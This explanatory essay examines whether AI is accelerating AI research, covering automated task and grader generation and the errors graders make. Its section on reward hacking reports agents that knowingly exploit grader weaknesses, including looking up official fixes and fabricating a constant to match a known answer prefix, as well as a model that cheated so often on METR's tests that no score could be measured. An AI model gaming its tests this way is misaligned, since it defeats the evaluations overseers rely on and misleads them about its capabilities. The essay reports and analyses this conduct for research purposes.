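Research involves many decisions about what to try next, which are broader than raising a given score but narrower than choosing a question. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

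With 129 moments, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. Opus 4.5's result is within that margin of 50%, while Mythos Preview's is clearly above 50%. But these moments were selected because the researcher had made a mistake, so a second human researcher would also tend to beat the first. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

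The two results together imply that if a share x of all decisions were wrong turns and the rest were strong moves, the model would win 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) of the time. It would win half the time if x were about 68%. Researchers who go wrong less than about two-thirds of the time should therefore keep making these decisions themselves and use the model as a second opinion. This is a rough guide, since it leaves out middling decisions and ties, and it applies to models from the spring.

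Claude does better on whole tasks than these figures might suggest. On the most open-ended coding work at Anthropic, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. The task was open-ended because nobody knew where the fault was, but it was clear that success meant stopping the crashes. A high success rate on work like this is good evidence that AI can find its own methods, but weaker evidence that it can choose its own targets.

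### Evidence from whole companies

METR assessed Anthropic's research as a whole and estimates that, on well-specified tasks, the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate from the benchmark index falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large.

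The confidence interval around the 1.9 figure is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The METR team was not unanimous about the headline figure either.

METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. So progress on well-specified tasks can roughly double while people still direct the work that matters most. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a number METR treats as very loose evidence. If it were right, most of that speedup would not be turning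 into faster model improvement. Slow evaluation design could be part of the reason, but so could limited compute, long training runs, or work that is faster without being more useful.

The evidence that could settle this is not public. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes details of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the material has several plausible interpretations. An outsider can't tell whether METR looked for a shortage of evaluations and found none, or never considered it as a separate possibility.

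Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy may depend on how broadly METR's headline figure applies. Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. But the threshold covers overall capabilities, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If AI is improving more slowly at work without clear scoring, Anthropic could still be below the threshold on the same data.

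Google DeepMind's account of its own progress was much more cautious. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Steering could mean telling an agent what counts as a good result or correcting a mistake it should not have made, and the 88% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

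By the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is close to Ord's broad use of the term. In that sense, the two accounts are compatible, since AI can help with nearly every step while people still steer most of them.

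### Scarce targets or weak performance on long projects

The table sets out who supplied what in the studies of separate research projects.

| Study | Who chose the question | Who chose the measures used during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training-code speed | People | People | 52 times faster; a person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours |
| Anthropic, weak supervising strong | People | People | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers |
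| InnovationEval | People | People | 15% of a human method's gain for one model, no gain for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Agents | Authors rejected both papers |
| *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* | Agents, within a set area | Agents | Workshop level at best, according to AI reviewers |

A shortage of targets does not explain the InnovationEval result, because people supplied the question and the score and the agents still did badly, even when they already had the answer. The other results fit that explanation very well. The agents probably did worse on InnovationEval than in the two successes because the experiments were of a different kind. Timing a small program gives a precise result quickly, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work. A post-training experiment costs more and gives a noisier result, so the agent has to think harder about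 which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations came from losing track of a long project rather than from lacking a target, and a better evaluation would not have prevented them. NeurIPS has a clear nine-page limit, but both papers ran onto a tenth page. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

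The agents' weak performance on long, expensive and noisy work explains more of the results than a special difficulty with setting targets does. The best evidence that skill in setting targets is scarce comes from the experts' comments on the agents' measures. The agents chose traits by hand and relied on a circular measure, both mistakes that an evaluation designer has to avoid. But they also made mistakes in planning, writing and budgeting, so the studies give no reason to think that evaluation design is harder for AI than the rest of a long project.

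That weakness may itself come from a shortage of evaluations during training. Labs have trained their models heavily on tasks with quick automatic scores, and they have few training tasks that last a week and reward good judgement about evidence. These studies can't test this explanation, because they all examine models after training. If it is right, giving an agent a better score for a particular project would help only a little, while better training environments might help a lot.

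The results are also going out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models than those tested in the shadow evaluations, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse on InnovationEval than recent ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers.

### A cleaner comparison

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who wrote the evaluation. The tasks with the clearest scores also had the quickest and cheapest experiments, and each study used different models, budgets and judges. A controlled comparison would give every agent the same model, question, time and computing budget, and change only who writes the evaluation. Some agents would get datasets, a score and a threshold that experienced researchers had prepared for that question, and the others would have to prepare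 their own before starting work. The experimenters would then score all the results on a final test that no agent had seen, because agents graded on their own evaluation could have written an easy one.

Human researchers should also attempt both versions. If agents did well with the prepared evaluation and badly with their own, while people did well with either, that would be good evidence that AI has particular difficulty setting targets. If agents did badly with both, the problem would be long research projects in general. If people also did much worse when they had to write their own evaluations in the time available, evaluation design would be hard for everyone, and the supply of evaluations would matter whoever did the research.

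Anthropic's project on weak supervision would be a convenient place to start because the held-out test data already exists. The company could give new agents the same question without the rubric or the prepared datasets, let them decide what to measure, and score their methods on the original tests. Ten repetitions at about $18,000 each would cost about $180,000. The experiments would still be short and cheap, so the comparison should also include questions where each experiment takes days.

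A study using open-ended questions graded by experts would need many projects. Suppose agents produce acceptable work half the time with a prepared evaluation and a quarter of the time without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 58 projects in each group. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model usage per project, so 116 projects would cost up to $348,000 before GPU time. Using the same questions in both groups would reduce the number needed. Finding graders would be harder than finding the money, because each paper takes days to review and needs someone who already knows its question well.

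## How AI systems write tasks and graders

Most of the tasks that labs train on don't need the scarce experts who can grade a research paper. AI systems already write such tasks by the thousand, along with the programs that score them. If the tasks are good enough, the supply of targets can grow with computing power rather than the number of people who write evaluations.

### The usual procedure

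A model proposes a task and writes or derives a grader for it. A filter removes tasks that are broken or impossible. A model then attempts the rest to show how hard they are, and the lab trains or tests a model on the tasks that remain. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) did all of this starting from source code alone.

To propose a task, an agent explores an existing program, picks a feature that users can reach from outside, and deletes the code behind it. In a calendar program, this might be the feature that repeats an event every second Tuesday. The agent then writes an instruction that describes what the feature should do but does not specify how to build it. People still choose software as the subject of the tasks, and they wrote most of the programs.

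To make the grader, an agent runs the original program on many inputs and records the outputs as the expected answers. It then removes any check that the instruction doesn't justify, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message. Nobody writes a test by hand, but an answer mostly counts as correct if it matches what the original program did, including any bugs that the later reviews miss.

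The filter runs each task in six fresh copies of its environment. The tests must fail in the two copies without the feature and pass in the four with the original code. Other agents look for leftovers of the deleted code and check that the tests agree with the instruction. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and the filter keeps a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. The agents apply rules that people designed.

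Ye and colleagues used the remaining 5,545 tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and chose five outside benchmarks to evaluate the result. The model's pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a set of software repair tasks, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on a test of command-line work.

Filtering mattered more than the number of tasks. Training on 1,000 filtered tasks brought the DeepSWE score to 17.6%, compared with 17.1% for about 8,000 unfiltered ones. A count of AI-written tasks is therefore a poor measure of target supply unless it excludes the bad ones.

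### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model without any tasks or programs from people, apart from one trivial starting example. The same model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks both the tasks and the answers.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and adds up every second one, starting with the first. For the input [5, 2, 9, 4], the sorted list is 2, 4, 5, 9, so the output is 2 + 5 = 7. The solver gets one of three kinds of question:

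- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [7] would be correct here.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The grader tries the program on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

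Training then works as follows:

1. The untrained model writes a first stock of tasks, starting from a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. In each round, the proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them. For induction, it takes a program from the stock and writes new inputs and a description.
3. The interpreter runs the program, and its output becomes the answer key. The task is invalid if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
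4. Valid tasks join the stock. The solver attempts a batch, and the interpreter shows which answers are right.
5. The training algorithm updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

The third step has gaps. A program that returns heads or tails at random would pass the two-run check half the time.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

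reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, the proposer earns 0.75, and if seven succeed, it earns 0.125. If all or none succeed, it earns nothing. One success in eight pays best, but the proposer can't aim for exactly one, because a task that hard will often produce none. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

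(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

This comes to 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.13 when p is 2%. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, so the rule favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a p of about 6%. The solver learns most from tasks it passes half the time, so the rule favours tasks somewhat harder than those, and the difference grows with the number of attempts.

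This training raised a small coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on tasks curated by people scored 48.6. The comparison is loose because the other models came from different projects and often had different starting points. Several of them did better on mathematics alone. When Zhao and colleagues started from a Llama model, their method scored 19.2, while one that used curated tasks scored 20.5. For small models, self-written tasks worked about as well as curated ones.

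Training the model to propose tasks contributed surprisingly little. The score of one version fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and to 43.8 when they instead removed induction tasks. The human decision about which kinds of task to include thus mattered about twice as much as training the model to write better tasks.

### Whether self-written tasks keep helping

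The smallest model in *Absolute Zero* seemed to level off within about 200 training steps, while two larger ones kept improving on tasks similar to those they trained on. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing methods plateau in longer runs because the problem-writing model learns to game its reward and writes artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver.

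It tests a remedy in which the same model also plays a third role, the guide. The guide scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a list of unsolved target problems. The researchers tried this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion parameters that had four attempts at each. This is good evidence that gains can last for many rounds. But somebody still has to decide what the model is practicing for, because the guide needs target problems.

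The filter also seems essential for stability. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), models trained on tasks like those in *Absolute Zero* and on a simpler artificial language. Without a filter on which self-written tasks entered training, performance collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. When the solver's reward came from its own signals, checking the proposer's work against true answers made the collapse faster.

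*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop can't add information on its own. This is strictly true, but it rules out less than it seems to. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, because the rules already determine which moves are good and the program only had to work out the consequences. Python's rules likewise determine what every program does, but not what customers want from a spreadsheet or which training method will work on a much larger model, so a lab can't expect self-play with an interpreter to teach a model those things.

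### Environments built from existing software

Labs already train models on past bug fixes, grading the models' attempts with the tests that programmers wrote for those fixes. AI agents can now build these RL environments themselves by restoring the software to its state before each fix.

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agents to build 45,320 working environments from about 572,000 proposed code changes to Python projects, for $891,000, or $19.66 each. Some environments were impossible, such as one whose tests accepted only a shortened code when the instruction asked for the full one. Others gave the answer away in the instruction. They spent another $576,000 on running models and selecting environments of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000. Each remaining environment cost about $163 in total, a little below the usual price range for a task that people build.

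Adding more environments kept improving the trained models, but the gains were roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the set adds about the same improvement, so the next improvement of that size takes twice as many new environments as the last. A lab in this position can keep improving its models, but to do so at a steady pace it needs a supply of environments that grows exponentially.

The largest set so far, described in *SWE-Universe* (2026), has 807,693 environments. An agent built them from public code changes and checked for tests that a model could pass by cheating. At this scale, there is no longer a shortage of ordinary bug-fixing tasks.

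Old software is hard to rebuild because its dependencies may no longer work. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates tasks by undoing past changes in the current version of the software. In simple cases this meant reversing the old edit, but in most cases an agent had to work out the equivalent reversal in today's code. The method turned 900 of 1,130 past changes into valid tasks. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of these tasks and the same share of the original versions, with the same outcome on about nine tasks in ten, so the automatic versions seem to measure much the same thing.

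The same method works on private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Qi and colleagues made 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial repositories and tested models on a subset of them. The strongest model solved 14.6% of that subset with three attempts at each task.

Longer tasks are also becoming available. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a model must rebuild an entire software project from a written description, and the project's own tests grade the result. An agent that could repair its failed attempts produced valid environments from 69.4% of a sample of projects, compared with 33.8% without repairs. Training on these environments raised a mid-sized model's score on a benchmark of such tasks from 23.8% to 46.4%. The first 3,000 environments added about 4.2 points per thousand and the next 2,577 about 3.8, so the gains showed little sign of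 levelling off.

That result is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement than it looks, because the model learned by imitating successful attempts by Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model that scores 55.9% on the same benchmark. A leading lab has no stronger model to imitate. *ProgramGym* (2026) also trained a model on recorded attempts, from 1,648 C, C++, Go and Rust environments, and the model's score rose from 34.9% to 42.8%. The reinforcement learning in *CodeMidas* is a better guide to self-improvement because MiMo-V2.5 learned from its own attempts.

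AI systems still often fail to get software running. *EnvAgent* (2026) calls this step a bottleneck and reports that the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code built working environments for an average of 23.5 of 54 projects, while a specialised group of agents managed 43.5. This engineering work has a clear test of success, so AI will probably get better at it quickly.

### Changing tasks that people wrote

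Another approach starts from a complete human-made evaluation and changes it to suit the current model. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software around an existing environment and leaves its grader unchanged. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated house, the layer can start the task with the mug hidden in a drawer, withhold part of the room's description, or add a second task that the model must also finish.

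An AI agent chooses the changes. It watches the model attempt the original task, diagnoses what went wrong, writes a change that targets the weakness, and runs the model again to see whether the new version is hard but possible. The human grader still works because the goal hasn't changed. Keeping the same goal saves a lot of checking, but it also means the method can't produce an evaluation of anything the original environments didn't measure.

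*BenchEvolver* (2026) uses an AI system to create new programming problems from ones that a model already solves reliably. The system first modifies the solution so that it needs a better algorithm, then writes a problem to match. Running the new solution produces the expected outputs. A separate model judged 97.7% of the resulting problems valid, compared with 79.3% when the system wrote the problem before the solution.

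The study also tested whether a model could learn from problems it wrote itself. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, turned 404 problems it had mastered into 586 harder ones and then trained on them. The table compares the results with those of training on human-written tasks, and does the same for the two other methods where this comparison is possible.

| Method | What people supplied | Score with human-made tasks | Score with AI-made or AI-modified tasks | Did gains continue? |
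|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | One trivial program | 48.6 | 50.4 | Larger models were still improving after 200 steps |
| *BenchEvolver* | 880 problems | 45.1 | 47.6, or 48.7 with both kinds | Only one round so far |
| *EnvHarness* | Environments and graders | 52.1 | 54.8 | Still rising at 300 environments |

All three advantages are between about 2 and 4 points. The scores come from different benchmarks, so only those in the same row can be compared, and even those comparisons are uncertain. The *BenchEvolver* figures are the best scores on 80 problems reached during training, so 2.5 points amounts to two problems. In this *EnvHarness* test, the model received written advice drawn from its earlier attempts, and its weights didn't change. Repeated runs in the paper's main experiment varied by nearly 3 points.

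The size of the advantage matters less for takeoff than its existence. Even if AI-made tasks were only as good as human ones, they would greatly increase the supply of targets, because a lab can produce them whenever it has spare computing power.

### What a usable task costs

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do the job of a team that writes training tasks. An agent receives an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by a target model. It has 45 minutes to write a new task that exposes the same weaknesses. The new task passes only if the target model succeeds on one to four of six attempts and the task has none of eight defects, such as being the original with the names and numbers swapped.

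Five leading agents each wrote 48 tasks, and only 10–21% of them were usable. The main problem was difficulty, with 75–85% of the tasks either too easy or too hard for the target model. The agents were good at identifying weaknesses, but they couldn't tell how often the target model would succeed without running it, and 45 minutes left little time for that.

One agent's score rose from 0.18 to 0.54 out of 1 when it had three hours instead of 45 minutes. It spent more but also produced more usable tasks, so its cost per usable task barely changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88. Across agents, a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 and took between 202 and 410 minutes.

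These prices cover only the writing agent, not the target model's attempts or the AI judge, which could easily cost more for long tasks. But even several times these prices would be well below what labs pay people. Time per task is hardly a limit either, since a thousand agents working in parallel at the slowest of these rates would produce about 3,500 usable tasks a day.

Luo and colleagues chose the easiest version of the job. They picked the 24 original tasks by hand, and the agents didn't have to choose a field, invent a format or decide what makes a task good. Ordinarily, an expert still has to say what a correct result looks like, and each new field needs its own experts. The best agent also differed by field. One came first on command-line work but produced nothing usable on business tasks.

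Measuring difficulty will probably take more time and compute as tasks get longer. If one attempt takes a model two days, six attempts take two days in parallel or twelve in sequence, and all six are wasted if the task turns out to be too easy. *From Repositories to Training Environments* avoids most of this work by estimating difficulty from the size of the software and how closely its parts depend on each other. The estimate is crude but useful, since the teacher model's success rate fell from 23.0% on the fifth of projects with the smallest scope to 13.4% on the fifth with the largest.

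### Rubrics and tests of behaviour

Many tasks have no exact answer that a program can check a response against. For these, a lab can use a rubric, a list of features that a good response should have, and ask a model to grade against it. AI can write the rubric too. Ye and colleagues mention a method called Agentic Rubrics, which scores changes to software against criteria drawn from the surrounding code, without running any tests.

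*AutoDataBench* shows how such a rubric is made. Claude Opus 5 read the target model's attempts at each task and listed the behaviours that a new task should bring out. It listed 125 across the 24 tasks. Most came from outright failures, but some came from points where the model had recovered from a mistake or avoided one that was easy to make. One entry describes a model that resolves a conflict between two documents by comparing their dates, without checking whether one replaces the other.

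People wrote the rules for which behaviours belonged on the list. Each behaviour had to be based on something in the records and be general enough that a different task could provoke it. When the same model later judged the new tasks, it had to quote the step where each behaviour could occur. The human work here was writing one set of instructions for all 24 rubrics.

This kind of rubric also makes it possible to generate behavioural tests, which put a model in a situation designed to bring out a particular behaviour and record what it does. The writing agents never saw the rubric, yet the tasks that passed the other checks earned 70–97% of the available marks for bringing out the listed behaviours. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a task needed to bring out only three of five behaviours for full marks. They still suggest that agents find it easier to target a weakness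 than to set the right difficulty.

Huang and colleagues told their system that a model was submitting code without running the failing test. In response, the system added a rule to the environment that rejected any submission until the model had run the tests, and then drew a general lesson from the attempts that followed. The researchers identified the weakness in this case, but the system normally looks for weaknesses itself.

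It is less clear how much a model gains from training on such material. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether training on a task that exposes a weakness helps to fix it. *Autodata* (2026), from Meta, comes closer to measuring the gain for work without simple answers. An agent writes training data, inspects it, measures the results and revises its method. This worked better than older ways of generating data for computer science research tasks and legal reasoning. Training the agent to do the job better brought a larger gain. The comparison was with other machine-made data, so it doesn't show that the agent can replace legal experts.

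The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that when a model acts as judge, its competence limits the reward it provides. A model trained on that reward may therefore stop improving once the judge can't tell the model's good answers from its best ones. Specialised training for the judge can raise this limit. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which a judge trained for the purpose agreed with people more than 90% of the time, while a general model did not reach that rate.

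A judge can also have information that the solver lacked. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, the judging model could see how each session had ended. Rubrics written with hindsight could let a model grade work it couldn't have done itself, but only after the outcome is known.

### When checking is easier than solving

The theoretical case for AI-written evaluations is that setting and checking a hard problem can take much less skill than solving it. Suppose a model multiplies the primes 3,607 and 3,803 to get 13,717,421, and the task is to find the factors of that number. Someone who tries the primes in order needs about 500 divisions to find the answer, but can check it with one multiplication. Computer scientists call such an answer planted, because the setter starts from the solution and hides it.

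Several of the methods above start from a known answer. *BenchEvolver* writes the solution before the problem, and *CodeMidas* deletes a feature that already works. The setter can therefore be less capable than the solver needs to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.5% of a set of hard programming problems, but only 56.8% of the new problems it had made from them. It could write problems it couldn't reliably solve because it had the answers when it wrote them.

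Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, even without a planted answer. A proof checker can mechanically confirm a proof that took years to find. In *Absolute Zero*, an interpreter runs a program in a fraction of a second, while the solver has to work out the result by reasoning.

Optimisation problems can be checked in a weaker sense that is often good enough. A lab can time two training programs to see which is faster, even though it can't easily confirm that either is the fastest possible. If the lab needs only steady improvement, it doesn't have to know how far it is from the best answer.

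A problem that is easy to check isn't necessarily useful for training. A lab could generate an unlimited number of factoring problems of any difficulty, each with a perfect grader, but a model trained on them would learn little except factoring. Tasks that teach skills that carry over to useful work are scarce, and a proof checker or interpreter can't identify them. Labs identify them by training a model on the tasks and testing it on something else, which takes much longer than checking an answer.

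The gap in difficulty between checking and solving narrows or disappears when an answer's value depends on what happens later. Someone usually has to pursue a research direction to find out whether it was worth pursuing. Checking a training method meant for the largest models requires a full-size training run, which costs far more than coming up with the method. A model can write a plausible rubric for such proposals, but the rubric is a forecast of how they will turn out, and making a good forecast takes research judgement.

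Planted answers don't help much here either. A lab could hide the results of old experiments and ask a model to predict them, which would give quick and reliable grades. But these tasks would teach the model what worked in the past, so they would be less useful for ideas nobody has tried. The results may also already be in newer models' training data.

### How much of each part AI has taken over

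Task writing is the part of evaluation design that AI has automated most. Agents choose a piece of software, build the environment, write the instruction and fix most of the problems that arise, for much less than human labour costs. Automation is most advanced in programming, where existing code provides both the material for a task and a working solution.

How far AI can automate grading depends on the field. An interpreter or proof checker can grade any number of problems that an AI system writes for itself. Many software environments still rely on tests that people wrote, although *CodeMidas* shows that agents can derive tests from the code alone. For work without exact answers, AI can write and apply a rubric, but its grades are only as good as its judgement. There is also much less evidence that a model can keep improving using such grades.

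Setting the success criterion is the least automated part of this work, and no system in these studies chose the ultimate goal of its training. People decided that *AutoDataBench* should accept tasks the target model solves in one to four of six attempts, and that *Absolute Zero* should reward the proposer for difficult tasks. They also chose the outside benchmarks used to judge whether *CodeMidas* had worked.

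Ye and colleagues set their rules once and applied them to all 5,545 tasks, so the criterion required very little human work per task. It isn't necessarily the largest part of the work that people still have to do. Setting criteria would become a serious limit if each new stage of AI research needed a new one, especially one that only a long and expensive experiment could show to be right.

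## Errors in graders and who checks the evaluation

A lab can have thousands of AI-written evaluations and still have too few good ones. A grader helps the lab only to the extent that it scores better ideas higher, and in a simple case we can calculate how much this matters.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

Suppose a lab has n ideas for improving its training method, scores them all and adopts the one with the highest score. Let c be the correlation between the score and the true value of an idea, and assume that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve). The chosen idea will on average be better than a typical idea by

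expected gain = c × m(n)

where the gain is in standard deviations of true value, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is m(n) standard deviations above average, but only a fraction c of that carries over to its true value.

For 100 ideas, m(n) is about 2.51. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives values of 3.85 for 10,000 draws, 4.86 for a million and 5.71 for 100 million. Going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the expected gain by about 54%, but the next hundredfold increase, to a million, raises it by only 26%. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the expected gain by 50% for any number of ideas.

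A lab with 10,000 ideas and a grader at c = 0.5 can expect a gain of 1.93. With a grader at c = 0.75, it can expect 2.89. The lab would need more than 100 million ideas to match that gain with the first grader. AI labour makes it easy to produce more ideas, but it may not raise c much.

The winner's score also exaggerates how good the winner is. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, only a fraction c² of the winner's lead is real. With 10,000 ideas and c = 0.5, the top scorer appears 7.7 standard deviations better than average but is only 1.9 better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This error does little harm by itself, because the top scorer is still the best choice and a lab that knows c can discount the score.

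The drug industry may already have been through a shortage of good evaluations. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved enormously. After the 1980s and 1990s, chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. They suggest that the laboratory tests and animal models used for screening got worse, on average, at predicting what works in patients. In their simulations, where good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between screening results and results in patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

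Scannell and Bosley explain the decline by arguing that a good screening model leads to good treatments, after which researchers move on to diseases that still lack a good model. AI labs use up good evaluations in much the same way. Scannell and Bosley conclude that the rate at which people create valid screening models may be the main constraint on drug research. This remains a hypothesis because the industry never measures most of the correlations involved, and costs also rose for other reasons, such as the need for new drugs to beat good existing ones. AI experiments also give answers much sooner than clinical trials. Still, drug research did become less productive while testing became vastly faster.

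### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula above assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true values, that correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then makes the result worse.

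For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/c² − 1) can be counterproductive, where c is the correlation between grades and true values. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no grader of research ideas is likely to reach. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the true values, as well as on the thickness of the tail.

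A loophole in a grader produces errors of this kind. Suppose one idea in 1,000 exploits a bug that scores it above every idea that doesn't, but is otherwise average. The chance that such an idea wins is about 10% among 100 ideas, and it is practically certain among 10,000. At c = 0.5, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 cuts the lab's expected gain from about 1.1 to nearly zero, so the extra research labour does harm until somebody finds the bug.

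### How often models exploit a grader

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measured reward hacking at the data company Scale AI. AI judges read 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task from one of five benchmarks. One judge labelled each pass, a second tried to overturn the label, and another model settled disagreements. To count as a violation, a run had to contain evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a specific weakness in a way that bore on its grade.

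On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, the share of passed tasks that involved a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of that drop came from agents looking up the official fix in the project's version history less often. The runs differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet, so the newer models may have had fewer chances to cheat.

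Some exploits take more ingenuity. In one command-line task, the agent knew the first six characters of the right answer. It invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result starting with those characters, and the grader accepted that result.

Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder, or about 24 times as long. METR considers neither figure reliable.

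Reward hacking rates vary too much between settings for a takeoff model to use a single number. Luo and colleagues cite a METR finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the first set let it see the scoring function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between zero and 13.9% across models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) attributes the 13.9% to a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning and notes that a related model without that training had a rate of 0.6%. It also warns against pooling rates from different studies. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

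Ambiguous tasks seem to make cheating more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones. This is a problem for the supply of evaluations, because the tasks labs lack are mostly ones whose goals are hard to state. The same study found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less over time, though it couldn't rule out that they had only shifted to hacking on harder problems.

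A grader can also be wrong when nobody cheats. In March 2026 METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and The Decoder reports that they would not have merged about half of those that passed the automated tests. METR had adjusted for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human code too.

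### How well AI judges agree with experts

For work that no program can test, c depends on the judgement of an AI model or a person. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared AI and human judgements of 50 research proposals written by nine AI systems. Two human experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at between 0.51 and 0.59, although some AI judges favoured proposals from their own model family.

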